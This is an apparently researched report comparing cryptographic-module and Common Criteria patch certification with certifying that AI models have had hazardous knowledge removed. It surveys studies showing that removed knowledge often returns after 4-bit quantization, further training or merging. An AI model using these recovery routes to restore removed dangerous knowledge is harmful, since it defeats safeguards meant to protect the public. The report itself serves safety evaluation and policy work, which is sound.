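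NIST recommends patching but does not waive the requirement to use validated modules, so an agency that patches has to explain to its own auditors why it is using an unvalidated module.

### The expedited route for repairs

FIPS 140-3 has a revalidation category for these repairs, called CVE after Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known flaws. It is for repairs that change something security-relevant. In version 2.4 of its management manual, NIST sets out roughly these steps:

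1. The vendor repairs the flaw and hires an accredited laboratory.
2. The laboratory checks that the security-relevant changes only correct the catalogued flaw. The vendor may make other changes only if the repair directly requires them, such as a new version number.
3. The laboratory examines each change for conflicts with FIPS 140-3 and confirms that the vendor changed nothing else.
4. It tests every assertion that the repair affects and runs a set list of regression tests, which is shorter than the full list. If the repair changes an algorithm in a way that calls for new algorithm tests, it repeats those too.
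5. The CMVP adds the repaired version to the existing certificate, with the same expiry date, and removes the old version.

The vendor also saves time because the module doesn't have to meet guidance published since its original submission, except NIST's guidance on handling catalogued flaws. The laboratory also doesn't have to calculate the shares of changed items, as it would under the UPDT category.

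The restriction to a single repair makes the laboratory's comparison easier, but it can mean more work for the vendor. A vendor whose current version already has new features can't submit that version under CVE. It has to add only the repair to the validated code, or use a slower category.

Until the CMVP accepts the repair, the flawed version is the validated one. After that, NIST considers the flawed version "in essence, Revoked". An agency that waited for the CMVP's acceptance must then patch, while one that patched early becomes compliant without further action. The CMVP may make an exception if the vendor shows that users can avoid the flaw by following the module's security policy, for instance by leaving a function switched off.

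Vendors must check the US National Vulnerability Database during and after validation, and address any security-relevant flaw inside the module. If a vendor does not, the CMVP can revoke its certificate.

### Go: releasing ahead of the certificate

The developers of Go's cryptographic module have dealt with a milder version of the problem, in which a new release added features rather than fixing a known vulnerability. In February 2026, Geomys reported that module version 1.26.0 had come out with Go 1.26.0 while the CMVP was still reviewing module version 1.0.0. Programmers choose the module version with a build setting, so they can update the rest of Go without changing the module.

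This arrangement limits the conflict because a repair elsewhere in Go does not change the module. Programmers who stayed with version 1.0.0 missed some improvements, such as a faster version of ML-KEM, a key-agreement method that should resist quantum computers. But if someone found a serious flaw in the module itself, its users would face the same choice as the federal agency.

The Go case also shows that testing is only part of the delay. The algorithm and functional tests for version 1.26.0 were complete, but the developers could not submit the module until NIST had separately validated its source of randomness. NIST had sent comments on that application, and the laboratory had not asked the developers for data that new test procedures might require. Geomys said the procedures did not appear to be public, so it had to rely on the laboratory's guidance.

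### How long vendors wait

*Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, a draft NIST guide (Celi, Calis et al., 2026), reports that in recent years testing and validation could take up to two years, while vendors of cryptographic software now release new versions every few weeks or months. It attributes the delay to limited staff, incomplete submissions and ambiguous documentation.

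The queue has become shorter. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*, an archive of daily copies of the CMVP's list, shows 226 modules on 3 August 2026 and 196 on 22 August. By 30 November, NIST listed 181, of which 172 appeared by name. NIST's *Modules In Process* explains what each status on the list means and who has to act next. Sorted in this way, the 172 modules were at these stages:

| Who has to act | Stage | Modules |
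|---|---|---|
| CMVP | Waiting for review to start | 13 |
| CMVP | Under review | 69 |
| CMVP | Checking the laboratory's answers to comments | 19 |
| Laboratory | Correcting the submission before review | 13 |
| Laboratory | Answering the reviewers' comments | 52 |
| Both, or NIST's billing staff | Final checks or payment | 6 |

The CMVP had to act on 101 of the modules and laboratories had to act on 65, so more reviewers would help with only part of the queue. Some laboratories had been slow too. One set of comments on a Cisco router module had been with the laboratory since January.

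Few modules now wait long for a review to start. Of the 13 that were waiting, nine had joined the queue since late October. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been waiting since 2025, one of them since August of that year.

NIST's list gives only the date on which each module reached its current stage, so it doesn't show the total wait. The archive has fuller histories of individual modules. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel network module shows that it joined the list by June 2025, waited 250 days for a review to start, and reached final checks 341 days after joining. Another sec-certs entry, for a series of Communication Devices products, starts in January 2024 and covers at least 924 days. The products had reached final checks by September 2024 but were waiting for review again in March 2026, so the entry may combine two submissions. The latest round took 116 days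 to reach final checks, including 71 days before review.

Archer (2026) reports in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that SafeLogic's latest module was submitted on 19 May, and expects validation before the end of the year. At the end of November, the CMVP was still checking the laboratory's answers to its comments.

In all three cases the count begins only after the laboratory finishes testing, so the vendor's total wait is longer. But these figures are probably a poor guide to urgent repairs, since the CMVP is supposed to handle CVE submissions faster.

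For ordinary updates, a vendor may have several submissions in progress at once. Google's BoringCrypto module appeared four times on the November list, at three different stages.

### Interim validations

In 2024 the CMVP tried to clear its backlog by checking some submissions less thoroughly. Modules checked this way received an interim validation, which lasts two years instead of five. According to NIST, the CMVP relies more on the laboratory's submission for these modules and exercises less oversight. *Final call to submit for interim validation*, by the testing laboratory atsec, describes the certificates as having "reduced assurance".

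The CMVP marks these certificates with a caveat. According to *FIPS 140 validation*, from California's Department of Health Care Access and Information (HCAI), a vendor can have the caveat removed by making a second submission in a newer format. If the CMVP accepts the submission, it also extends the certificate by three years.

The interim validation option was temporary. The CMVP set a deadline of 1 October 2024 for requests, according to a notice that appears in Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, and vendors could not make one once reviewers had started on their report. The CMVP also warned that it would have less time for other work while it cleared the queue. Submissions closed on 1 December 2024, and the CMVP planned to return to normal reviews in 2025.

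This compromise was fairly honest, because the laboratory still tested the module and buyers could see from the caveat and the short validity period that the CMVP had checked less. But the CMVP postponed some of the work, because each vendor that wanted the full five years had to submit again.

Slow validation can also leave a certificate far behind the product. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, makes FIPS modules for each long-term Ubuntu release, one every two years (Coggill, 2024, *NIST CMVP Interim Validation & Jammy FIPS*). Ubuntu 22.04 came out in April 2022, but five entries for its modules were still on the CMVP's list in November 2026. Some may be second submissions after an interim validation, but the list does not identify those.

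### Automating the paperwork

NIST hopes to shorten the process permanently through automation. At present, a reviewer may have to work out which test requirements apply to a module and then find that the laboratory has left some out. In the system that Celi and colleagues describe, the laboratory enters the module's type, security level and capabilities, and a server returns a list of the evidence required. The laboratory submits that evidence in a standard machine-readable format, all at once or in parts, and the server immediately reports anything missing.

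The server also assembles the module's security policy from sections that the laboratory submits, so every policy follows the same template. Human reviewers still have to check that a submission makes sense as a whole, for example that nobody has entered a network switch as a software module.

NIST published the draft guide on 15 April 2026 and took comments until 1 June. It is still reviewing them, but NIST's Celi and colleagues plan no further updates to the publication. The CMVP is already adding parts of the system to its working environment this year. atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* lists a conference talk by Celi on how the CMVP would adopt the system.

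Automation should help most with incomplete submissions, which are a large part of the problem. It will do less to shorten the time a laboratory needs to attack a casing or read source code. The first phase covers only full submissions of new modules and leaves CVE repairs and new operational environments for later, on the assumption that the same tools will work for them. NIST justifies the project partly by the patching dilemma, so it is odd that vendors with an urgent patch will wait longest for a direct benefit. They may benefit indirectly if reviewers spend less time on new modules.

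### Certifying the patch process in advance

A certification body can also examine a developer's patch management procedure before a patch is needed. Annex IV of the European Union's 2024 EUCC rules lets a developer include this procedure in the original certification. It must cover how the developer creates and releases patches, how the product installs them, and how evaluators will check that the installation mechanism works.

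During certification, the laboratory verifies that the developer built the mechanism as described and that it works as claimed. It also checks that the target of evaluation is separate enough from the parts the developer expects to patch, so that changes to those parts do not affect the target's security. The certification body includes the results in its public report.

The developer can then use the procedure for three kinds of patch, and has five working days to take the next step:

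| What the patch concerns | What the developer must do | What the certification body does |
|---|---|---|
| Functions outside the target of evaluation | Report the patch to the certification body | Leaves the certificate as it is |
| A minor change defined in advance | Send the patch to the laboratory for review | Takes appropriate action on a new version of the certificate |
| A confirmed vulnerability with critical effects on security | Send the patch to the laboratory for re-evaluation, but may release it meanwhile | Starts the related certification work |

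The third case addresses the conflict between patching and certification by allowing the developer to release an urgent patch, and customers to install it, while the laboratory re-evaluates the product. Customers then don't have to keep using a product with a known critical flaw while they wait, although the patch probably changes important security code and reaches them before an evaluator has examined it.

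If a patch makes a major change to fix a newly found vulnerability whose effects are not critical, the developer still has to follow the ordinary procedure for changed products. This gives developers a reason to describe a borderline flaw as critical, and the section on patches does not define "critical".

The certification body here has approved a procedure, but not each patch it produces. A good procedure makes a bad patch less likely but can still let one through. For example, the installation mechanism may reliably reject a patch that someone has tampered with, but it will install a genuine patch that contains a programmer's mistake, because it checks where the patch came from, not whether the repair is correct.

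ISO/IEC TS 9569, a technical specification published in 2023, extends Common Criteria in the same way. It adds assurance requirements for patch management that cover the initial product and the developer's processes, but not tests of the patched product. It gives certification authorities options for using the resulting evidence when a developer wants to certify a patched version, and leaves the choice to each scheme.

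### Can a certificate keep up with a fast product?

These delays would be a greater problem for AI models, which developers often update within weeks. If certification took 341 days, the time Intel's module took to reach final checks, a developer releasing a new version every six weeks would release eight more versions before it finished. Even if certification took 116 days, the length of the latest round for Communication Devices, the developer would release two.

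A late certificate may be useless. Most customers will have moved to a newer version, and those who kept an older one because of certification may be using a worse product. If the authority itself advises people to install uncertified versions in an emergency, customers may also start treating certification as a formality, and developers could then reasonably question paying for it.

A developer's speed is not evidence that its new version is safe. A certificate is useful because an independent laboratory has tested the version it names. If untested versions can carry the certificate too, customers can't tell which ones a laboratory has examined, and the developer has less reason to pay for the next test. Frequent releases arguably make independent testing more important, because each release could introduce a mistake.

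The waiting times support this second view. Intel's module waited 250 of its 341 days for a reviewer to start, and better staffing or automation could eliminate much of that delay without removing any tests. Where the tests themselves take too long, the authority can let customers use a new version without calling it certified. NIST does this when it recommends an unvalidated patch, and the EU does something similar when it lets a developer release a critical repair before re-evaluation.

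The same separation would suit removal certificates for AI models, and emergencies would be rarer. An agency has to replace a flawed cryptographic module quickly because the old version is dangerous. A new AI model is often just more capable than the last one, so the developer could keep offering the certified checkpoint while a laboratory tests its successor. Customers would wait for the improvements, but they would not be exposed to a known flaw.

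An emergency would arise if someone found an easy way to recover the removed knowledge from a certified model. The developer should then release a repair at once if it has one, and the issuer should withdraw the old certificate without waiting for the repaired model to be tested. The repaired model would have no certificate until it passed its tests.

Advance approval of the update process would be harder to adapt. The EUCC's first case depends on a clear boundary between the target and the parts the developer patches. A developer may be able to draw that boundary around the software that serves a model, but further training can change any of the weights, including those the laboratory tested for the removed knowledge. An issuer could approve a training procedure in advance only if it had good evidence that the procedure does not restore that knowledge.

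## Do small changes to a model leave removed knowledge removed?

Common Criteria and FIPS 140 allow some changes with little or no new testing because an expert on the product can determine what each change affects. For example, an engineer can compare two versions of a cryptographic module and show that a new logo does not change the encryption code. A removal certificate could work this way only if an expert could predict whether removed knowledge would stay removed after an ordinary model update. When researchers tested several kinds of update on unlearned models, the knowledge often came back after changes that looked harmless. How much came back depended largely on how the developer had removed it.

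Most removal methods give a finished model a little extra training. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted text, so the model becomes less likely to produce it. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the unwanted text as an example of a bad answer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disturbs the model's internal signals on text about the unwanted subject. Developers usually add a penalty for forgetting anything else, because gradient ascent alone can ruin the whole model.

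### Quantization

Quantizing a model to 4 bits can bring back removed knowledge, even though quantization involves no new training data and so looks like the safest update. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six unlearning methods, all variants of gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO). They trained a model on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, used these methods to remove part of the news collection or the novels, and then rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits. With the four variants that penalized damage to the model's other abilities, the models kept on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits made little difference.

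One of the Harry Potter tests measured how closely a model could continue passages from the novels word for word, on a scale from 0 to 100. The removal method here was gradient ascent with a penalty:

| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| After removal | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |

At full precision, the unlearned model looks just like the one that never saw the novels. After quantization, only the unlearned model reproduces passages from them. Quantization can't add passages that a model never learned, so the unlearned model's weights must still have contained them.

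The explanation is simple arithmetic. Quantization rounds each weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

Q(*w*) = Δ × round(*w*/Δ), where Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(N−1) and N is the number of bits.

If the largest weight in a block is 200, the rounding step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. If removal moves one weight from 30 to 33, both values round to 25 at 4 bits, so the quantized model has the same weight it would have had without the removal. At 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so they still differ. Removal methods change most weights only slightly, to protect the rest of the model, so 4-bit rounding can erase most of those changes.

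Larger changes survive rounding better but can do more harm. Zhang and colleagues tried bigger training steps, limited to the parts of the model most involved with the unwanted text. In the Harry Potter example, the 4-bit score fell from 75.6 to 16.4. But with another variant, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

Later work mostly confirms the problem. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B, with the worst results at 4 bits and results close to those of full precision at 8 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports that 4-bit quantization consistently brings removed knowledge back.

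Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, propose a "durability certificate" for models that answer no more than 5% of questions about the removed facts correctly at each of 16, 8 and 4 bits. They tested seven removal methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using facts about invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. Three removed little even before quantization. The other four passed at 16 bits but failed at 4 bits, one only narrowly, at 5.1%. With the method that removed the most, correct answers rose from 0.8% at 16 bits to 15.1% at 4 bits.

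Khan and Sohel's own method passed in all three runs, but the model's accuracy on facts it was supposed to keep fell to about 4.5%, compared with more than 50% for the methods that failed. An issuer that tested only whether the targeted knowledge was gone would have certified the model despite this loss.

Two details limit what an issuer can conclude from this experiment. Khan and Sohel stored the removal in an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. When they merged the adapter into the main weights before 4-bit quantization, the knowledge did not return, so the outcome depended on how they packaged the model. Their finding that 8-bit quantization is harmless is also doubtful. At 8 bits, accuracy on the removed facts was exactly zero for every method, including the three that scored above 55% at both 16 and 4 bits. A fault in the simulated 8-bit rounding seems more likely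 than perfect removal. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence on 8-bit models.

### Further training on unrelated data

A developer might next train the model on a subject unrelated to the removed knowledge. In a small test in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that unrelated data sometimes brought removed knowledge back. They had Llama-2-7B memorise lists of first names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", then removed the lists from the model until it never produced the pair. Further training on the parts of the lists that ended with "Anthony" brought the pair back in every trial, although "Mark" never followed "Anthony" in the new data. Training on English female names brought it back in 20% of trials, and training on gibberish in 9%.

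It is also hard to say which data is unrelated. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the form of a sentence can matter more than its subject. They started with a version of Llama-2-7B that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and removed everything about 10 of them. They then tried to bring back those authors' full names with one of two kinds of further training:

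- other facts about the same 10 authors, such as birthplaces
- questions asking for the full names of different authors.

After 50 steps of removal by gradient ascent, training on facts about the same authors restored none of the names, even after many steps. Training on questions about different authors restored names after only a few steps. A developer who screened the new data by subject would therefore have rejected the set that restored nothing and accepted the one that restored names. The removal had probably taught the model to avoid a certain form of answer, and the questions about different authors trained it to use that form again.

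Yoon and colleagues also repeated an earlier benchmark with the same amount of training on each kind of data. Meaningless filler text restored about as much Harry Potter knowledge as text about the novels did. Hu and colleagues found a much weaker effect with gibberish, so results for one model and removal method may not apply to another. Rewording the unwanted questions in many ways before removing them made the removal last longer.

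Some removal methods withstand small changes better than others. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge removed with the JensUn++ method did not return after further training on harmless data, or after the developer removed more topics. The tests used three models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

Removing more knowledge from a model can bring back knowledge removed earlier. *ICU-Bench* (2026) put models that handle both text and images through 100 removals in a row and kept retesting the first. With some methods, the knowledge removed first partly came back later. An issuer that tested only the latest removal would miss this, just as one that checked only the latest minor change under Common Criteria could miss how the changes add up.

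### Further training on related data

Training on related subjects is riskier, even when the new text does not contain the removed facts. Hu and colleagues tested this with WMDP, a benchmark whose questions serve as a proxy for knowledge useful for building weapons. They removed this knowledge from two models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, then trained them on a small amount of related public text that did not answer any of the test questions. GPT-4 rated the models' answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

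These are the average ratings for Zephyr-7B when the removal was stored in an adapter. The model scored 5.92 before removal.

| Removal method | After removal | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

Most of the knowledge came back with every method. Results for RMU were more mixed, because the model recovered easily on multiple-choice questions but not when it had to complete sentences. An evaluator who used only one kind of question could have concluded either that the knowledge had come back or that it hadn't, depending on which kind they used.

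A model that recovers removed knowledge after training on related text may simply have learned the subject again from that text. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to rule this out, starting from a strict definition of removal. If a model has completely forgotten whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, its final weights give no clue to the year and would look the same if the true answer were different. This is written I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ the weights before removal, U the removal process, and I mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another.

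Deeb and Roger could not measure this directly, so they collected facts that do not imply one another and divided them into groups. They tried to remove all the facts from the model, then retrained it on four of the groups and tested it on a fifth group. The retraining data did not contain the test answers, so any answers the model recovered must have remained in its weights. They summarized the result as the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

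They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tried three removal methods: gradient ascent with a penalty, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% whenever removal had done little other damage. One of the datasets covered broad academic subjects, so even facts from one field could bring back removed facts from another, if the same removal had covered both.

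Results differed for invented birthdays, which the model had learned only in a later round of training. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, though still high for RMU. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a rate that low may mean that almost nothing came back. Deeb and Roger warn that tests with freshly taught facts can make removal look more durable than it is. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) supports the distinction, reporting that across eight removal methods for models that handle images and text, knowledge from the original training disappeared more slowly than knowledge added later.

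This also matters for the other experiments, because Zhang and colleagues, Khan and Sohel, and Yoon and colleagues all used text that the models had learned in an extra round of training. Their results are already poor, and the same methods might do worse on dangerous knowledge that a model learned from the web.

### Merging and pruning

Developers sometimes merge models by averaging their weights, usually to combine skills. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses merging to combine removals. The method starts with several copies of one image model, each with a different concept removed. It keeps only the largest changes in each copy and averages them. Because the copies are all close to the original model, the merged model can lose several concepts and remain useful.

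Merging with a model that never underwent removal is more worrying. Suppose two models have the same ancestor, with weights θ₀. One has a removal edit *r* and the other has a new skill *c*. Their average is

½(θ₀ + *r*) + ½(θ₀ + *c*) = θ₀ + ½*r* + ½*c*.

The merged model has only half of the removal edit. Only a test would show whether half is enough, but there is reason to doubt it because rounding can undo even a full edit.

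*Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) gives some reason for optimism, at least for image classifiers. When two models are merged, knowledge they share tends to survive, while knowledge only one has suffers interference. If the developer really removed the knowledge from one model, merging might therefore weaken the other model's copy. If the removal only hid the knowledge, both models still have it, and it may well survive the merge.

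Pruning, which deletes weights or whole neurons to make a model smaller, can also be used to remove knowledge or skills. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) describes cutting 2% of the neurons in certain layers at a time, choosing those that mattered most for an unwanted skill. In the largest OPT model, this made perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, 64 times worse on computer code and twice as bad on general text. The coding skill evidently depended on some neurons more than others, but those neurons also helped predict general text. Hu and colleagues also point to earlier research in which retraining restored knowledge after pruning.

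Pruning for efficiency leaves the surviving weights at full precision, so it should not undo a removal the way rounding does. It can still cause a problem for a certificate about training history. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) found that which weights are pruned depends on the training data. If a developer prunes a model and later removes somebody's data, the pattern of missing weights may still reflect that data.

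There is much less evidence on merging and pruning than on quantization and further training. Developers also combine these steps, and *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024), an early study of such combinations, notes that there are far too many for one study to cover.

### Methods built to survive later changes

Some newer methods keep knowledge removed far more reliably. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) argue that older methods fail because they edit parts of the model that the unwanted subject shares with harmless ones. Their method finds the strongest patterns in the proposed edit, which are mostly shared, and suppresses them before changing the weights, so the edit mainly affects details specific to the unwanted subject.

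Sondej and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on biology questions from WMDP. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that the model assigned to each word or word fragment of the right answer:

| Later change | No removal | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| 8-bit quantization | 16.2 | 13.8 | 2.0 |
| 4-bit quantization | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| Training on unrelated encyclopedia text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
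| Training on general biology text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Training on text from the removed subject | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |

Four of the five changes made almost no difference to the RepSelect model. The fifth, training on the removed subject, nearly doubled the probability but left it far below the original. NPO looks poor here partly because every method had to stop once it had disturbed the model's general abilities by a small fixed amount, and NPO had removed very little by then.

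The wider tests covered three models and five datasets, and all involved training on held-out text from the removed subject. RepSelect's reduction was 4 to 40 times that of the best older method, but it was not always large in absolute terms. For one harmful tendency, rather than a body of knowledge, the probability per word fragment was only 13% lower than in the original model. The largest of the three models has about 16 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

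*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), which uses learned gates to control what the model recalls, also reports good results after quantization. The edited model answered 24.4% of WMDP questions correctly at 16 bits and 25.4% after conversion to 8 bits. Guessing would give about 25%. When the gates were learned directly on a 4-bit model, it answered 26.3% correctly.

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and redirect the model's internal signals each time it runs. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that this lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on questions about cyberattacks from 43.1% to 26.5%. Because this method doesn't edit the weights, there is no edit for rounding to erase. But it suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. According to *K-Bench* (2026), such methods may leave the underlying knowledge intact, and anyone who has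 the weights can run the model without the redirection. The method could support a certificate about the model's behaviour on a hosted service, but not one about whether the knowledge can be recovered.

### Models that never learned the material

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, avoided the problem of hidden knowledge by filtering the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats. In the stricter version, they dropped every document with at least two keywords, about 8% of the main training set. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and did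 not visibly harm unrelated abilities.

These models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on up to 300 million tokens about biological threats, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. A developer who continues training on ordinary web text could easily use far more than that, some of it about biology. Filtering the original data therefore protects a later version only if the developer also filters the new data.

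The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training combined with information supplied in the prompt. A certificate for a filtered model would have to state that it covers the knowledge stored in the model, not what the model can do with a search engine. Filtering also works only for material that the developer identifies before training, so the developer cannot use it to fulfil a request to erase somebody's data from a finished model.

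### Durability depends on the removal method

No single verdict on an update fits every model. Four-bit quantization can undo one removal and leave another intact, so an issuer would need to know the method before it could judge the change:

| Removal method | 4-bit quantization | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent or NPO, with a penalty for other damage | Often restores most of the knowledge | Related data often restores it, and unrelated data sometimes does |
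| RMU | Unclear, because it had removed little in Khan and Sohel's test | Restores most of it on multiple-choice questions |
| RepSelect | Almost no effect in one model | Almost no effect from other subjects, partial recovery from the removed subject |
| Redirecting signals while the model runs | Little effect | The weights still hold the knowledge |
| Filtering the training data | Should have little effect, since there is no edit to erase | Resists a large but limited amount, even on the removed subject |

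*Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) found a similar spread among models that generate images. Some recovered an erased concept quickly, while others needed extensive retraining.

The durable methods deserve some caution because fewer people have tried to break them, and older methods also passed the tests used at the time. RepSelect is better supported than most. Sondej and colleagues also tried an attack designed for it, which recovered less than ordinary retraining did, but they were testing their own method. Filtering has a firmer basis because a model cannot contain hidden knowledge that it never learned, although it may have learned some of the material from documents that the filter missed.

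### Why a change in weights is hard to trace

Anyone with two checkpoints can subtract one from the other and see exactly how much each weight has changed. This comparison is more precise than most descriptions of a software update, but much less informative. A programmer can usually explain what a changed line of source code does, but a changed weight takes part in many of the model's calculations, and its new value is not enough to tell which knowledge it affects.

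The size of a change also doesn't reliably show whether removed knowledge stays removed, because the removal may have moved the weights so little that rounding them undoes it. Size is an unreliable guide for software under Common Criteria too, but there the authority can ask the developer what an edit does.

Sondej and colleagues found that different subjects overlap closely in Llama-3.1-8B. In one layer, they identified the 50 strongest patterns in the model's signals when it processed the unwanted biology text. The same patterns accounted for 36% of the variation in its signals when it processed harmless text on related subjects. They then measured what share of the analysed part of each weight change fell within these patterns. The share was 34% for retraining on the unwanted subject, between 33% and 41% for the older removal methods, and about 6% for RepSelect. The older methods had edited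 much the same parts of the model that retraining would later change back.

This kind of analysis could become a rough form of impact analysis. Sondej and colleagues prove a result for a single layer under simplified conditions. Let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be the strengths of the patterns in the training signal from the unwanted text, in descending order. If the removal avoids the strongest *k* patterns entirely, and retraining changes the layer in exact proportion to that signal, the share of the retraining that can interfere with the removal is

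ε = (sum of σᵢ² for all *i* > *k*) / (sum of all σᵢ²).

When a few patterns dominate, this share is small and most of the retraining does not overlap with the removal edit. An evaluator could measure the overlap between a real update and the original removal in a similar way. But the proof does not rule out the model relearning the same facts through other weights, and a real update would rarely match the assumption about proportions.

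For quantization, *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the fraction of edited weights that still differ from the original after rounding. In Llama-3.2-1B, edits concentrated in a few layers survived better than edits spread across the model. A low fraction would be a clear warning, but a high one would show only that the edit had survived, not that it had removed the knowledge in the first place.

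Even a perfect map of where a model stores each fact would not be enough. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that a model that can no longer retrieve a fact directly can often still infer it from related ones. For instance, after a person's workplace is removed, the model may still contain the names of the person's colleagues and their employer. To remove the fact properly, the developer must also remove enough of these supporting facts. A later update that adds one of them back could restore the answer without stating it.

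### Can developers confine knowledge to known parameters?

The designers of a cryptographic module choose its boundary in advance. Some researchers try to give knowledge a similar boundary by controlling where a model stores it during training. A model normally learns from each example by calculating a gradient, which determines how far to adjust every weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to block part of the gradient so that examples on a chosen subject adjust only a chosen region of the network, which the developer can delete afterwards.

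Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved on this with a method called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and treat three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as unwanted adjusts only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as harmless runs with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
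- Text without a clear label can adjust everything.

After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero. In a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, once the reserved weights had learned Spanish from labelled text, unlabelled Spanish text mostly adjusted those weights by itself. This is useful because labels are never perfect. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous biology documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

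They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They then measured how much biology text it took to bring the model back to the level of one that had learned the subject normally:

| Removal method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and neighbouring subjects | 92 million tokens |
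| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

By this measure, deleting the reserved weights worked about as well as never showing the model the articles. The method required about 6% more computing power to reach the same level of general knowledge. Some unwanted knowledge leaks into the rest of the network, but the leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Models in commercial use are thousands of times larger, and it is not clear that the trend continues that far.

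With such a boundary, the certificate could list the reserved weights, and anyone with a later checkpoint could easily confirm that they were still zero. This would show that the developer had not restored the deleted region, but not that the knowledge was still absent, because ordinary further training can store the same facts in any of the other weights. A cryptographic module's boundary stays in place when the vendor changes code outside it, but this boundary works only while the developer keeps directing what the model learns about the unwanted subject into the reserved weights.

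A developer could in principle do that for every update, using the same reserved weights and clearing them again before each release. An evaluator could then inspect a known procedure as well as test the model. But the developer has to plan for this before the original training and decide which subjects may need removing. Models already in use have no such reserved weights.

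## How do existing AI rules decide that an updated model needs checking again?

Lawmakers and AI developers have already written rules for when a changed AI product needs another check, though not with removal certificates in mind. Several of these rules closely resemble the split between minor and major changes. Others depend on how much computing power went into the change, or simply on the date.

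### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before releasing such a system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment, which covers matters such as accuracy, training data and human oversight. The Act's rules on these assessments, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*, require a new assessment after any "substantial modification".

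*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains how Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial change. A change to a released system is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

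This is close to the Common Criteria idea of a major change, because it depends on the effect of a change and not on how much code or data is different. It is also ambiguous in a similar way to the EUCC's definitions. In the article, compliance has to be "affected", but Recital 128 refers to changes that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Under the article's wording, somebody has to establish an effect, while under the recital's, a reasonable doubt may be enough. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

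CERRE points out that the definition also doesn't specify whether a change must be for better or worse, so a change that improves compliance could count as substantial. The EUCC's definition requires a possible adverse effect, although repairing an exploitable vulnerability counts as major anyway.

The largest difference is who does the checking. Common Criteria requires an independent laboratory to examine a product after a major change. Under Article 43, providers of systems for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment and education, assess those systems themselves. A biometric system may need assessment by an independent body, but its provider can choose self-assessment if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards. A substantial modification may therefore lead only to another self-assessment.

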